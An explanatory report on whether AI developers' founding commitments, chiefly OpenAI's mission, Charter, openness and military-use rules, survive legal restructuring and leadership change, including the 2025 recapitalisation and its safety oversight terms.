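# Whether AI developers' founding commitments survive restructuring and leadership change

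## What would it mean for a developer's founding commitments to last?

A founding commitment is a promise about purpose or conduct that a developer makes at or near its start, in a public statement, a policy or a legal document. Several companies that build the most capable AI systems began with public promises about safety, the public good or limits on profit. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, started in 2021 as a company with a stated public purpose. Some developers have since changed their legal form, taken billions of dollars from investors or lost many of the people who made the promises, and observers disagree about how much the promises still matter.

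Suppose a researcher persuades the three founders of Alder, an invented young AI company, to promise never to release a model that fails its safety tests. For years the promise is easy to keep, because Alder's models are too weak to do much harm. In the ninth year, a model fails the tests. By then two of the founders have left, the company has a new legal form and new investors, and the people deciding whether to release the model have never met the researcher. Most of the value of the researcher's early persuasion depends on what these people do.

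Developers expect some of their most important decisions to come late. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic explains that it designed the trust, whose trustees elect most of the company's directors, for "key junctures" whose consequences would reach far beyond Anthropic.

Between the promise and the decision, a company may go through a restructuring, which is a change in its legal form or in who owns and controls it. It may also go through a leadership change, in which founders, chief executives or directors leave or lose their posts. A promise can weaken without either, because mission drift, the gradual movement of an organisation's conduct away from its stated purpose, can happen under the same people and the same legal documents. *Anchors Aweigh*, a management theory paper by Grimes, Williams and Zhao, defines drift as a break that audiences see between what an organisation does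 and what they took it to stand for. The paper also describes how founders' early claims about what an organisation is can work against drift. These claims tend to guide its first policies and routines, which its staff then repeat and reinforce. A promise can therefore last through habit after the people who made it have left, even without legal enforcement.

### Directors and their duties

Habit may not hold against a large enough sum of money, so much of the argument about AI developers concerns legal form.

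A nonprofit can earn money and pay salaries, but it has no owners. Under US tax law, as the IRS explains in *Inurement/private benefit*, no part of a charity's net earnings may go to the benefit of a private shareholder or individual. Stockholders own a for-profit company and can receive its profits. In both, a board of directors has the final say over the organisation's affairs and normally appoints the chief executive.

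Directors have fiduciary duties, which Ethics Unwrapped's *Fiduciary Duty* defines as legal obligations to act in someone else's best interest rather than one's own. Morrison Foerster's *Ask a MoFo*, a law firm's guide for directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, divides these duties into loyalty and care. Loyalty means putting the company and its stockholders ahead of oneself. Care means learning what one reasonably can and deliberating before making a decision.

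Whether a founding commitment lasts depends a lot on whose interests the company's directors must serve. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider employees, customers or the public only to the extent that doing so advances the stockholders' financial interests, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026). A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter, the document that creates the company. OpenAI's for-profit arm and Anthropic are both PBCs.

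That rule is weaker than the name "public benefit corporation" suggests. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the members of the public who are supposed to benefit. Only stockholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, and in a private company they must together own at least 2% of the shares. OpenAI's *Our structure* valued a 26% stake in the company at about $130 billion in October 2025, so a 2% stake was worth roughly $10 billion. Once a company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough.

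A stockholder who meets that requirement must still overcome a statutory protection for directors. A PBC director's balancing decision stands if the director was informed and had no personal stake in the outcome, and if a person of sound judgement could approve the decision. The Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, first applied this protection in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026). A private PBC short of money had agreed to a financing that would raise two existing investors' combined stake from about 25% of its stock to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued the directors who had negotiated it (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, 2026). When an ordinary company sells control, its directors must seek the best value reasonably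 available for stockholders. The judge held that this duty does not apply to PBC directors because it conflicts with their duty to balance. He left open whether courts should examine such sales more closely, and dismissed the suit because the stockholders had not overcome the statutory protection.

The ruling helps a board that wants to turn down a rich buyer for the sake of its mission, but the same protection would cover an informed and disinterested board that weighed the mission and then accepted the offer. The PBC form permits directors to honour a founding commitment but puts little pressure on them to do so. The form is also not hard to leave. Cooley notes that in 2020 Delaware dropped the requirement that a supermajority of stockholders approve a conversion into or out of PBC status.

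### Owning the profits and holding control

It matters a great deal who chooses the directors, and often it isn't whoever owns most of the company. An ordinary share carries both a claim on the company's profits and a vote, but a company can separate the two by issuing several classes of shares with different rights. Control rights are the legal power to appoint and remove directors or veto decisions.

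OpenAI is an example of how far control of a company can differ from ownership. When its latest restructuring closed in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation (the original nonprofit under a new name) held 26% of the for-profit company. Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Despite its minority stake, the Foundation alone appoints every director of the for-profit company and can replace them at any time, by OpenAI's account. That power comes from a special "Class N" share. Bracy (2026) and her fellow campaigner Orson Aguilar point out in their commentary, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% and still control the board.

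Anthropic has also separated money from votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the share classes in the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. Whereas OpenAI's Class N confers control, Anthropic's Class N shares carry a normal claim on profits and no votes except where the law requires them. Their holders are mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google. A single Class T share has no claim on profits, and the trustees who hold it use it to elect a majority of the board.

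### Three tests of whether a commitment has lasted

People who argue about whether a developer has kept its promises are often applying different tests. One may point out that the mission statement still has its original sentence, another that the board could in principle stop a release, and a third that a product was released early. It helps to consider wording, authority and conduct separately.

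- **The wording test:** does the promise still stand, in the same words or in words that mean the same?
- **The power test:** does anyone still have the legal power to make the company keep the promise, and enough independence to use it? A person or body empowered to put the stated purpose above the investors' wishes is a mission guardian.
- **The conduct test:** does the company act on the promise when doing so is costly, for instance when it means a late release or a lost contract?

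In the ninth year of the Alder example, the company's website and charter still carry the promise never to release a model that fails its safety tests. A committee of the board can still block a release. Then a rival announces a launch date, and Alder's new model fails one of its twelve safety tests. Management labels the launch a "research preview", which in its view is not a release, and opens the model to forty million users. The committee learns of this two days before the launch and does not object. Alder passes the wording test, since its promise is unchanged, and arguably passes the power test, but it fails the conduct test.

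Researchers who study organisations call this gap decoupling. In its familiar form, an organisation has a policy and does not follow it. In their review *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell argue that another form has become more common and does more damage, in which an organisation follows its policy but the policy does little for the goal. An AI developer could run every safety test it promised and still learn nothing about the dangers the promise was meant to address. The conduct test therefore has to check more than whether the developer followed its procedures.

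*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) compares AI companies' conduct with eight commitments that 16 of them made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. These were not founding commitments, but they are useful here because all the companies agreed to much the same text. The researchers scored each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83%, Apple scored 13%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

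Companies made nearly identical commitments, but their visible conduct differed widely. The scores are still only a rough guide. The researchers gave a company a zero whenever they found no adequate public documentation, and companies have reasonable grounds for not disclosing how they protect their weights. The indicators also mix easy actions with hard ones, so a high score does not show that a company would keep a promise that required a real sacrifice. This is the hardest thing for outsiders to observe, because a quietly cancelled release leaves little trace.

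An organization can also follow a practice without having a formal policy on it. Desai (2026), in *Decoupling in a Different Way*, studied community policing across a national panel of US police agencies. Agencies that used the practice more were more likely to have a formal policy on it, but the link was weaker where competing pressures gave an agency reason to stay flexible. A developer might likewise behave carefully for years while avoiding a written commitment to do so. Failing the wording test is therefore weak evidence about conduct, though it leaves everyone else with less to hold the company to.

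The result of the power test can also differ from how the developer behaves. In its *November update*, Not For Private Gain, a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, compared the final terms with the company's first proposal and added that how OpenAI implements the structure may matter more than the legal outcome. A power that nobody uses offers protection only if its existence makes managers more careful, and outsiders may not be able to tell for a long time whether it does.

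### Revising a promise and abandoning it

A developer should sometimes change its promises, because founders write them when they know least about the technology, and some will turn out to be mistaken. Suppose Alder also promised to publish all its research, on the theory that openness keeps AI safe, and later finds that some of its results would help people build weapons. If it withholds those results and keeps publishing the rest, it has revised the promise by changing the terms to serve the original purpose. If it stops publishing because competitors copy its work, it has abandoned the promise, because it has put something else ahead of that purpose.

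Alder would probably give the safety reason in both cases, and its managers might sincerely believe it, so outsiders have to judge by other signs. A change is easier to trust if the company announces it well before the promise becomes inconvenient than if it does so the week the promise would have blocked a launch. It is also easier to trust if the new rule restricts the company about as much as the old one did, or if someone with no financial interest approved the change.

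Grimes and colleagues make the general case for tolerance. Organisations face many conflicting and shifting values, and an organisation that never departs from its original mission may fail to adapt. *Drifting effectively* (2019), Cambridge Judge Business School's summary of their paper, gives the example of Google, which began with a mission to organise the world's information and later moved into robotics and biotech. Audiences saw these moves as deliberate additions to what Google already was. The argument is sound within its scope, but the benefit it describes is to the organisation, which keeps its reputation. A company could keep its audience content by explaining a change skilfully and still have abandoned a promise that protected other people.

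### Why durability matters, and why it is not enough

The question matters especially to longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. A standard objection is that most such effects "wash out" over time as later events overwhelm them. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill replies that advanced AI could prevent much of this later change, for example by enabling AI systems to enforce institutions indefinitely. He connects this to lock-in, a state in which values or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time. If AI developers help bring about lock-in, the values they act on at that point could matter for far longer than the companies exist. Shaping a developer's values now is one of the few ways a small group might affect this, but it works only if the influence lasts until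 then.

However, a lasting commitment does not guarantee a good result. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill recommends keeping options open and delaying events that could force civilisation onto one path. The same caution applies inside a company. If Alder's founders had written their first-year safety tests into a charter that nobody could amend, the company might still be running those tests exactly as written in its ninth year, even if they covered dangers that no longer mattered and missed ones that did. It would then fail the conduct test because it had kept the original wording.

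## What did OpenAI promise at its founding, and how has the wording changed?

OpenAI made its founding promises in two documents. On 8 December 2015 it filed the certificate of incorporation that created the nonprofit in Delaware. Three days later, co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever announced the new organisation on its website. They wrote that it would advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, free of any need to earn a financial return. They also promised that OpenAI would share any patents with the world and encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code. It would "freely collaborate" with other institutions, a phrase that the online encyclopedia EncycloReader repeats.

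The certificate is worded more carefully. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit filed with California's charity regulator, includes a copy. The corporation's specific purpose is to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The technology is to benefit the public, and the corporation "will seek to open source" it "when applicable". The corporation's property is "irrevocably dedicated" to these charitable purposes, and no income or assets may ever benefit a director, an officer or any other private person. If the corporation dissolves, its remaining assets must go to another charity or to a government for a public purpose.

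The certificate makes a firm promise about property but not about openness. The phrases "seek to" and "when applicable" leave the decision to OpenAI, and in the registration form the nonprofit wrote only that it "wants to" share its plans and capabilities openly. OpenAI also told the California regulator that it wanted to help the world build safe AI, but the legal purpose in its 2015 certificate never mentions safety.

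Subject to charity law, the board could try to change even the firm promise by rewording the purposes to which the property was dedicated. Under the bylaws attached to the same form, the nonprofit's directors were also its only members, and the members could vote on amendments to the certificate. Opponents of OpenAI's later restructuring still relied on the certificate. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that the restructuring first proposed would go against the certificate and so exceed the corporation's legal powers.

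### The Charter of 2018

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a page of principles that opened with a new statement of its mission, which was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI said it would try to build safe and beneficial AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so.

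Under "broadly distributed benefits", one of the Charter's four principles, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It declared that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. It also said that it expected to need substantial resources, and that it would act to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. The Charter does not include the 2015 promise of freedom from the need to generate a financial return. OpenAI published it about a year before creating a company to raise money from investors.

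The Charter's best-known promise, in the section "Long-term safety", is that OpenAI would stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions. It left the details to case-by-case agreements and suggested, as a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In the same section, OpenAI committed itself to the research needed to make AGI safe. It later quantified that commitment by pledging a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023 to a team called Superalignment.

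Keeping this promise would require a very large sacrifice, which makes it a good test of conduct. But OpenAI decides when it applies. Suppose Alder, the invented company from earlier, believes it is eighteen months from AGI, and OpenAI believes its own AGI is twenty months away. OpenAI could honestly doubt Alder's estimate, expect to catch up, or judge that Alder isn't careful enough to deserve help. All of these are easier to believe in a close race, which is the situation that worried OpenAI when it made the promise.

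But in its third principle, "technical leadership", OpenAI held that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy would not be enough. A company that believes this will be reluctant to conclude that it is time to step aside.

Under "cooperative orientation", OpenAI promised to work with other research and policy institutions and to provide public goods. In 2018 that included publishing most of its AI research. It expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in future, but to increase the importance of sharing research on safety, policy and standards.

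OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in September 2025, a few weeks before completing its restructuring. The status of the pledge to stop and assist was less clear. In a 2025 comparison of safeguards at stake in the restructuring, Not For Private Gain marked the pledge as present under the old structure and "unknown" under the proposed ones. The mission statement at the top of the Charter was still the official mission in September 2026. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board of the OpenAI Foundation, repeated it almost word for word in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026).

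### The mission in the tax filings

Most US charities must file a tax return called Form 990 each year, which asks for a brief description of their mission. The IRS makes the forms public, so anyone can see how OpenAI described its purpose from year to year. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* lists nine filings, covering 2016 to 2024.

| Tax years | Central aim | Wording on safety | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | Openness |
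|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, 2017 | Advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" | "help the world build safe AI technology" | Yes | "openly share our plans and capabilities" |
| 2018, 2019 | Same | Same | Yes | None |
| 2020 | Same, without "as a whole" | Same | Yes | None |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI "that benefits humanity" | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Yes | None |
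| 2022, 2023 | Build general-purpose AI "that safely benefits humanity" | Same as 2021, plus "safely" | Yes | None |
| 2024 | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | None | No | None |

OpenAI's filings contain six versions of its mission statement, and so five changes, which appeared in the filings for 2018, 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2024. The programmer Simon Willison found the same five when he loaded the texts into software that tracks edits (*The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, 2026). Gioino (2026) mistakenly counted six changes in a Fortune article, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. The word "safely" appeared only in the filings for 2022 and 2023, not in every filing before the last one, as Gioino wrote, though all eight of those earlier filings mentioned "safe" AI in some form.

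In 2021, OpenAI changed its goal from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying the technology itself. That change has had less attention than the deletion of "safely". The last rewrite also removed a promise that OpenAI had kept through every earlier rewrite, that AI's benefits should be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". The phrase "all of humanity" still implies that the benefits should reach everyone, but not that they should be shared evenly.

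These changes happened slightly later than the tax years suggest, because OpenAI signs each form late in the following year. According to Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a page of data from the 2018 filing, an officer signed that form in November 2019. The sentence about openness therefore disappeared from the form after OpenAI had set up its capped-profit company, which limited investors' returns. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the 2024 form on 17 November 2025, twenty days after OpenAI announced that its restructuring was complete. The previous form, which included both "safely" and "unconstrained", dates from November 2024.

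The phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" thus stayed in the mission for years after OpenAI had begun taking investors' money. It was still true in a narrow sense, because the nonprofit files the form and did very little itself after 2018. Its expenses fell from $51.5 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, on Siviq's figures, as the work moved into the company it controlled. In 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, its revenue was $44,485. But the same forms credited the nonprofit with GPT-3, DALL-E and other products of the company, which did need to earn a return, so the mission line alone gave readers a poor idea of how OpenAI paid for its research.

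The line's legal weight is also uncertain. Willison points out that the IRS can use it to judge whether a charity is sticking to its mission and deserves its tax exemption. But the line is a description written for the form, and a charity can change it without changing its legal purpose. In its 2018 filing, OpenAI left out the openness sentence but reported no significant changes to its governing documents.

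OpenAI made a smaller edit a year before the better-known one. In its account of the year's work, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022 stated that every company in the group was legally bound to pursue the mission, for example by following "uncompromised principles of safety and broad benefit", "unencumbered by profit incentives". The 2023 return kept the statement but dropped the example. OpenAI signed that return in November 2024, shortly after raising $6.6 billion from investors on the condition that it change its structure or treat the money as debt. OpenAI rewrites this passage every year, so one edit is weak evidence, but it suggests that the language about profit was already becoming awkward before the restructuring.

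### Does the loss of "safely" matter?

Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, brought the deletion to wide attention. In *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, he argues that the new wording signals that OpenAI now puts profits ahead of the safety of its products. He notes that OpenAI dropped "safely" and "unconstrained" together, and that the change coincided with the restructuring. He also argues that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety if neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's mentions it.

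The word's absence from the tax form may matter little, though, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware imposed binding safety duties when they allowed the restructuring. The main one, in *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), requires the company's directors to "consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues and to disregard the stockholders' financial interests.

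However, the duty depends on the mission's wording. A director making a safety decision must ask what would best ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A director who believes that AI will soon cure diseases could sincerely answer that a faster release, with some added risk, serves this aim. Under the older wording, a colleague could have replied that the benefit had to arrive safely. That reply is harder to make under the new wording, though the colleague could still argue that an AI disaster would not benefit humanity.

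OpenAI says it changed its wording and approach to serve the same goal. In a passage that Gioino quotes, the company wrote that it had "rephrased" its mission and planned to achieve it mainly by "attempting to build safe AGI" and sharing the benefits. The history partly supports this. The sentence in the 2024 filing comes from the Charter, so OpenAI had been using it in public for seven years. The older filings also contained both versions. In OpenAI's return for 2020, the mission line is about digital intelligence, while the account of the year's work calls the mission the development of AGI "that benefits humanity".

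The explanation omits that the Charter's mission statement came with a page of commitments, including a promise in the next sentence to try to build "safe and beneficial" AGI. On the tax form, the mission statement appears without those commitments. OpenAI had room there for a longer statement, as the eight earlier filings show, and chose not to use it. The same return still mentions safety further down, where the account of the year's work refers to AI "that safely benefits humanity" and describes the board's new Safety and Security Committee.

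OpenAI added "safely" to its mission late, and it still promises safety elsewhere, sometimes in legally binding terms. The loss of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" probably matters more. That phrase dated from the founding announcement, and OpenAI has replaced it with nothing as strong outside the narrow area of safety and security decisions. Its removal also best fits the restructuring at the time, which removed the limits on investors' returns. Ebrahim's reading explains the whole rewrite better than it explains the loss of "safely", which made the headlines. But he overstates the Foundation's loss of control when he treats its 26% stake as a loss of nearly three-quarters of that control, because the Foundation still appoints all the company's directors.

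### OpenAI's wider language about safety and ethics

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) examined a much larger sample of OpenAI's language than its mission statement: 424 articles from its website and 30 research publications, dating from December 2015 to July 2025. They grouped related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safely" and "safety" counted as one, and tallied each concept by year. They also used software to cluster short phrases by meaning. Finally, they read the documents that mentioned ethics to see how OpenAI used the word.

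Only 16 of the 424 web articles contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it just once. The article that used it most was about the hiring of a compliance officer whose previous job title had included the word. Academic publications mentioned ethics more often, in 31 of the 180 that the researchers reviewed. Two of the three that mentioned it most had co-authors from outside OpenAI.

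Mentions of safety in the web articles rose from 13 in 2016 to 121 in 2019, fell to 24 in 2021, then rose to 384 in 2023 and 687 in 2024. Early articles referred to a "concrete safety problem", while later ones often used terms such as "safety testing" and "safety check". Wilfley and colleagues conclude that safety has become a signal of compliance and risk management, that it has crowded out questions of justice and social benefit, and that OpenAI has moved far from its initial mission. They call this ethics-washing, the use of ethical language to protect a company's reputation without limiting what it does.

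The counts support only part of that. They are raw totals, so a year with more or longer articles will have higher counts for almost every word, and the 2025 figures stop in July. Words also change meaning. "Policy" peaked at 143 mentions in 2017 because, in reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. The word "ethics" did not appear in the web articles from 2015 to 2018, so there is little sign of an early ethical vocabulary that OpenAI could later have lost. It may still have lost ideas that it once expressed in other words, such as openness and even distribution.

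OpenAI wrote about safety more in 2024 than in any earlier year, and the next year it removed the word "safely" from its mission. The deletion is therefore hard to read as part of a general retreat from talking about safety. The increase in writing about safety is much weaker evidence about OpenAI's conduct, since a company criticized for unsafe products has good reason to talk about safety more.

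### Sharing research and model weights

Openness was the first founding promise that OpenAI dropped from its mission. In January 2016, a month after OpenAI was announced, Sutskever had already written to his co-founders that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He explained that the "open" in the name meant everyone should share in the benefits, and that it was fine not to share the science. OpenAI published this email only in 2024, during a dispute with Elon Musk, who had received it, so people who joined or gave money because of the 2015 announcement could not have known about it.

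OpenAI had at least warned publicly, in the Charter, that it would publish less, and it soon did. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse, then released it in stages, finishing by November. In 2020 it did not release the weights of GPT-3, but let approved developers send requests to the model on OpenAI's servers. It told the IRS that it reviewed every app before launch. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, OpenAI published a technical report that omitted the model's size, training data and training method. In its filing for that year, OpenAI listed the report among its "widely-impactful research".

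OpenAI's decision to delay releasing the full GPT-2 model looks like a revision of its promise for the sake of safety. It stated the risk, released smaller versions while it watched for misuse, and then released the full model. When it withheld details about GPT-4, OpenAI explicitly cited both the competitive landscape and the safety implications. Outsiders could not tell how much of the secrecy safety alone would have justified, so it is unclear whether OpenAI was revising the promise for safety or abandoning it to stay ahead of competitors.

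Meanwhile, OpenAI came to describe openness in terms of access. In its filing for 2023, it noted that the public could use its models for free through ChatGPT. In its filing for 2024, it presented the free release of its o1-mini model as part of its commitment to making AI's benefits widely available. Free access is more useful to most people than a file of weights, but OpenAI can withdraw it or change its terms at any time. Releasing weights gives up that control, because nobody can recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded.

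In August 2025 OpenAI partly returned to open releases with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Anyone can download, modify and use them commercially. In October 2025 it added versions for classifying content under developers' own safety policies. OpenAI kept the training data private, and its most capable models stayed closed. The releases fit the certificate's wording about open-sourcing technology "when applicable" much better than they fit the 2015 announcement. OpenAI had become more open in practice than it was in 2023, but it made no new promise to stay that way.

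### Military use

OpenAI's former ban on military use was in its usage policies, the rules for its customers. The 2015 certificate and the Charter do not mention armed forces. Until January 2024, the policies listed "military and warfare" among the forbidden uses. On 10 January, OpenAI removed the phrase in a rewrite that it described as clearer. Journalists at The Intercept noticed within days. OpenAI replied that its rules still forbade customers to harm people or develop weapons, but that some national security work fitted its mission, such as a project with the Pentagon's research agency on securing software.

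OpenAI soon took on military work. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, a maker of military drones and other weapons, to improve defences against hostile drones. In June 2025 the US Defense Department gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. Charity Navigator's *Openai Inc*, a page on a charity-rating site, lists news reports of another deal with the US military in 2026.

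There is a reasonable case for the change, since a blanket ban on military work rules out harmless projects, such as protecting an army hospital's software, along with dangerous ones. But OpenAI did not make that case before it changed the rule, and the new rule is much less restrictive. Shooting down drones is also fairly close to using weapons, even in defence. The Charter commits OpenAI to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity, but this does little to settle the matter because people disagree about whether a stronger US military protects humanity or endangers it.

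## Who has legally controlled OpenAI since 2015, and what binds it now?

The original nonprofit has controlled OpenAI since 2015, but its control covers much less than it once did. At first it did the research itself. It had no stockholders, and its directors were its only members, so nobody could buy a vote over its decisions or a share of its profits. It therefore depended on donors just as its researchers were concluding that progress in AI required far more computing power.

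### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a partnership, OpenAI LP, to raise the billions of dollars it expected to spend on computing and staff. OpenAI (2019) said it knew of no existing legal form that would let it raise that much and still serve its mission. The nonprofit ran the business as general partner. Investors and employees were limited partners, with a claim on the profits but no control.

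Each investor agreed in advance to a maximum return, set as a multiple of the amount invested, and everything above it belonged to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors the multiple was 100, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake earned $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get the remaining $500 million. TechCrunch, which used the same $10 million example at the time, reported a worry that OpenAI would end up no different from other AI startups.

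A hundredfold return is rare even for successful startups, so the cap would matter only if OpenAI became enormously valuable. OpenAI had that outcome in mind, since it expected success to create "orders of magnitude" more value than it would owe its investors and employees.

OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds, but it has not published them. The forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap doubles in under four years, and it never limits the return on an investment that grows more slowly than 20% a year.

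The cap was one of several protections. All investors and employees signed agreements that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if it cost them some or all of their stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts. OpenAI warned that it might update the structure "as the world changes", though it described its commitment to the mission as permanent.

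Four months later, Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its technology, but only for technology "short of A.G.I.", as Fortune (2019) reported. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, said that OpenAI could license any given technology but was not obliged to. If OpenAI succeeded, the nonprofit would therefore both receive the profits above the caps and decide what to do with AGI. Sam Altman repeated the promise about AGI to the US Senate in 2023.

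This was the structure under which the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, only to reinstate him within days.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

By late 2024 OpenAI had a strong financial reason to restructure, because the $6.6 billion it had just raised would otherwise become debt. Ebrahim notes that the new structure could not cap profits. In December OpenAI published a plan under which a new public benefit corporation would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

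Under this plan the nonprofit would have been a minority stockholder with no special powers. Press reports in January 2025 put its proposed stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain calculates as between 9% and 19% of the company. The plan would also have removed most public oversight. State attorneys general supervise charities, and they could oversee OpenAI's business only because a charity controlled it.

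On 5 May 2025 OpenAI's board announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and "constructive dialogue" with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) described a more active role for the two attorneys general, crediting their "engagement and prompting". Jennings had opened her review in October 2024, before OpenAI published its plan. The lawyer Tyler Whitmer, interviewed on 80,000 Hours' podcast *OpenAI*, gives some of the credit to campaigners, including his own group, for encouraging the two offices to take on a wealthy opponent. Official pressure probably mattered more than the campaigning, because the offices could go to court and the campaigners mostly could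 not.

The May announcement kept nonprofit control but ended the profit caps. In a letter to employees, Altman argued that the capped-profit structure made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He wrote that OpenAI would need hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions. He wanted a simpler structure in which everyone held ordinary stock.

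The argument has some merit, because if many companies compete, no single one is likely to earn the extreme profits that the cap was meant to redirect. But then the cap would rarely have limited anyone's returns, and investors would have had little reason to make its removal a condition of their funding. They may have disliked its complexity, and they may also have thought that extreme profits were still possible. By October 2025 the company was worth about $500 billion, so an investor who had bought in at a valuation below $5 billion and avoided dilution in later rounds would already have passed a hundredfold return.

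Not For Private Gain describes a different gap in the May plan, which could leave the nonprofit in control of the company but free the company's own directors from their duty to put the mission first. The existing company's operating agreement put the charitable mission above everything else, but the directors of an ordinary PBC have no such duty.

### What OpenAI agreed to in October 2025

The attorneys general closed part of that gap by setting conditions for not objecting to the restructuring. OpenAI accepted the conditions in a memorandum with California and a similar statement from Delaware, and completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

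Under the first main condition, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. Both powers come from its Class N stock, not from its 26% of the ordinary equity. If it gave up the Class N stock, it would lose control even if it kept every ordinary share. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up that stock.

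The Foundation can remove directors, but so can stockholders by a two-thirds vote, as Not For Private Gain found in the company's certificate. Stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Based on October 2025 holdings, a removal the Foundation opposed would have needed about 90% of all other shares, so it could not have passed without Microsoft, which held 27% of the company. The Foundation would fill the empty seats, so the other stockholders could remove a director for putting the mission first but could not choose the replacement.

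The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell the business or its material assets, issue more Class N stock, or create most new kinds of stock whose holders can vote on directors.

The company's mission must also be identical to the Foundation's. This matters less than it may seem to, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all claim to serve humanity (Lévesque 2026, *Public Good or Private Gain?*). A more distinctive requirement is that the company use the principles of the OpenAI Charter to carry out its mission. These include the promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it, which had been in doubt earlier in 2025. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but pointed out that the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally.

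The directors' duty to consider only the mission is limited to safety and security issues. Neither the memorandum nor the company's certificate defines a safety issue, and the directors themselves decide what counts as one. If managers wanted to move 200 engineers from safety testing to a new shopping product, the directors would have to disregard the revenue if they treated the move as a safety decision, but could weigh it against the risk if they treated the move as a staffing decision.

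The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power. It can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over its safety and security actions. The committee's authority comes from a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published. At the time of the settlement, its four part-time members were the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who chairs it, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Whitmer calls them a good team but doubts that four volunteers can do the job without staff. They would also have to be willing to block a product worth billions.

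The attorneys general tried to give the Foundation's board some independence from the company's. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but may attend its meetings and must receive all the information its directors get. Within a year, at least one other Foundation director also had to be off the company's board.

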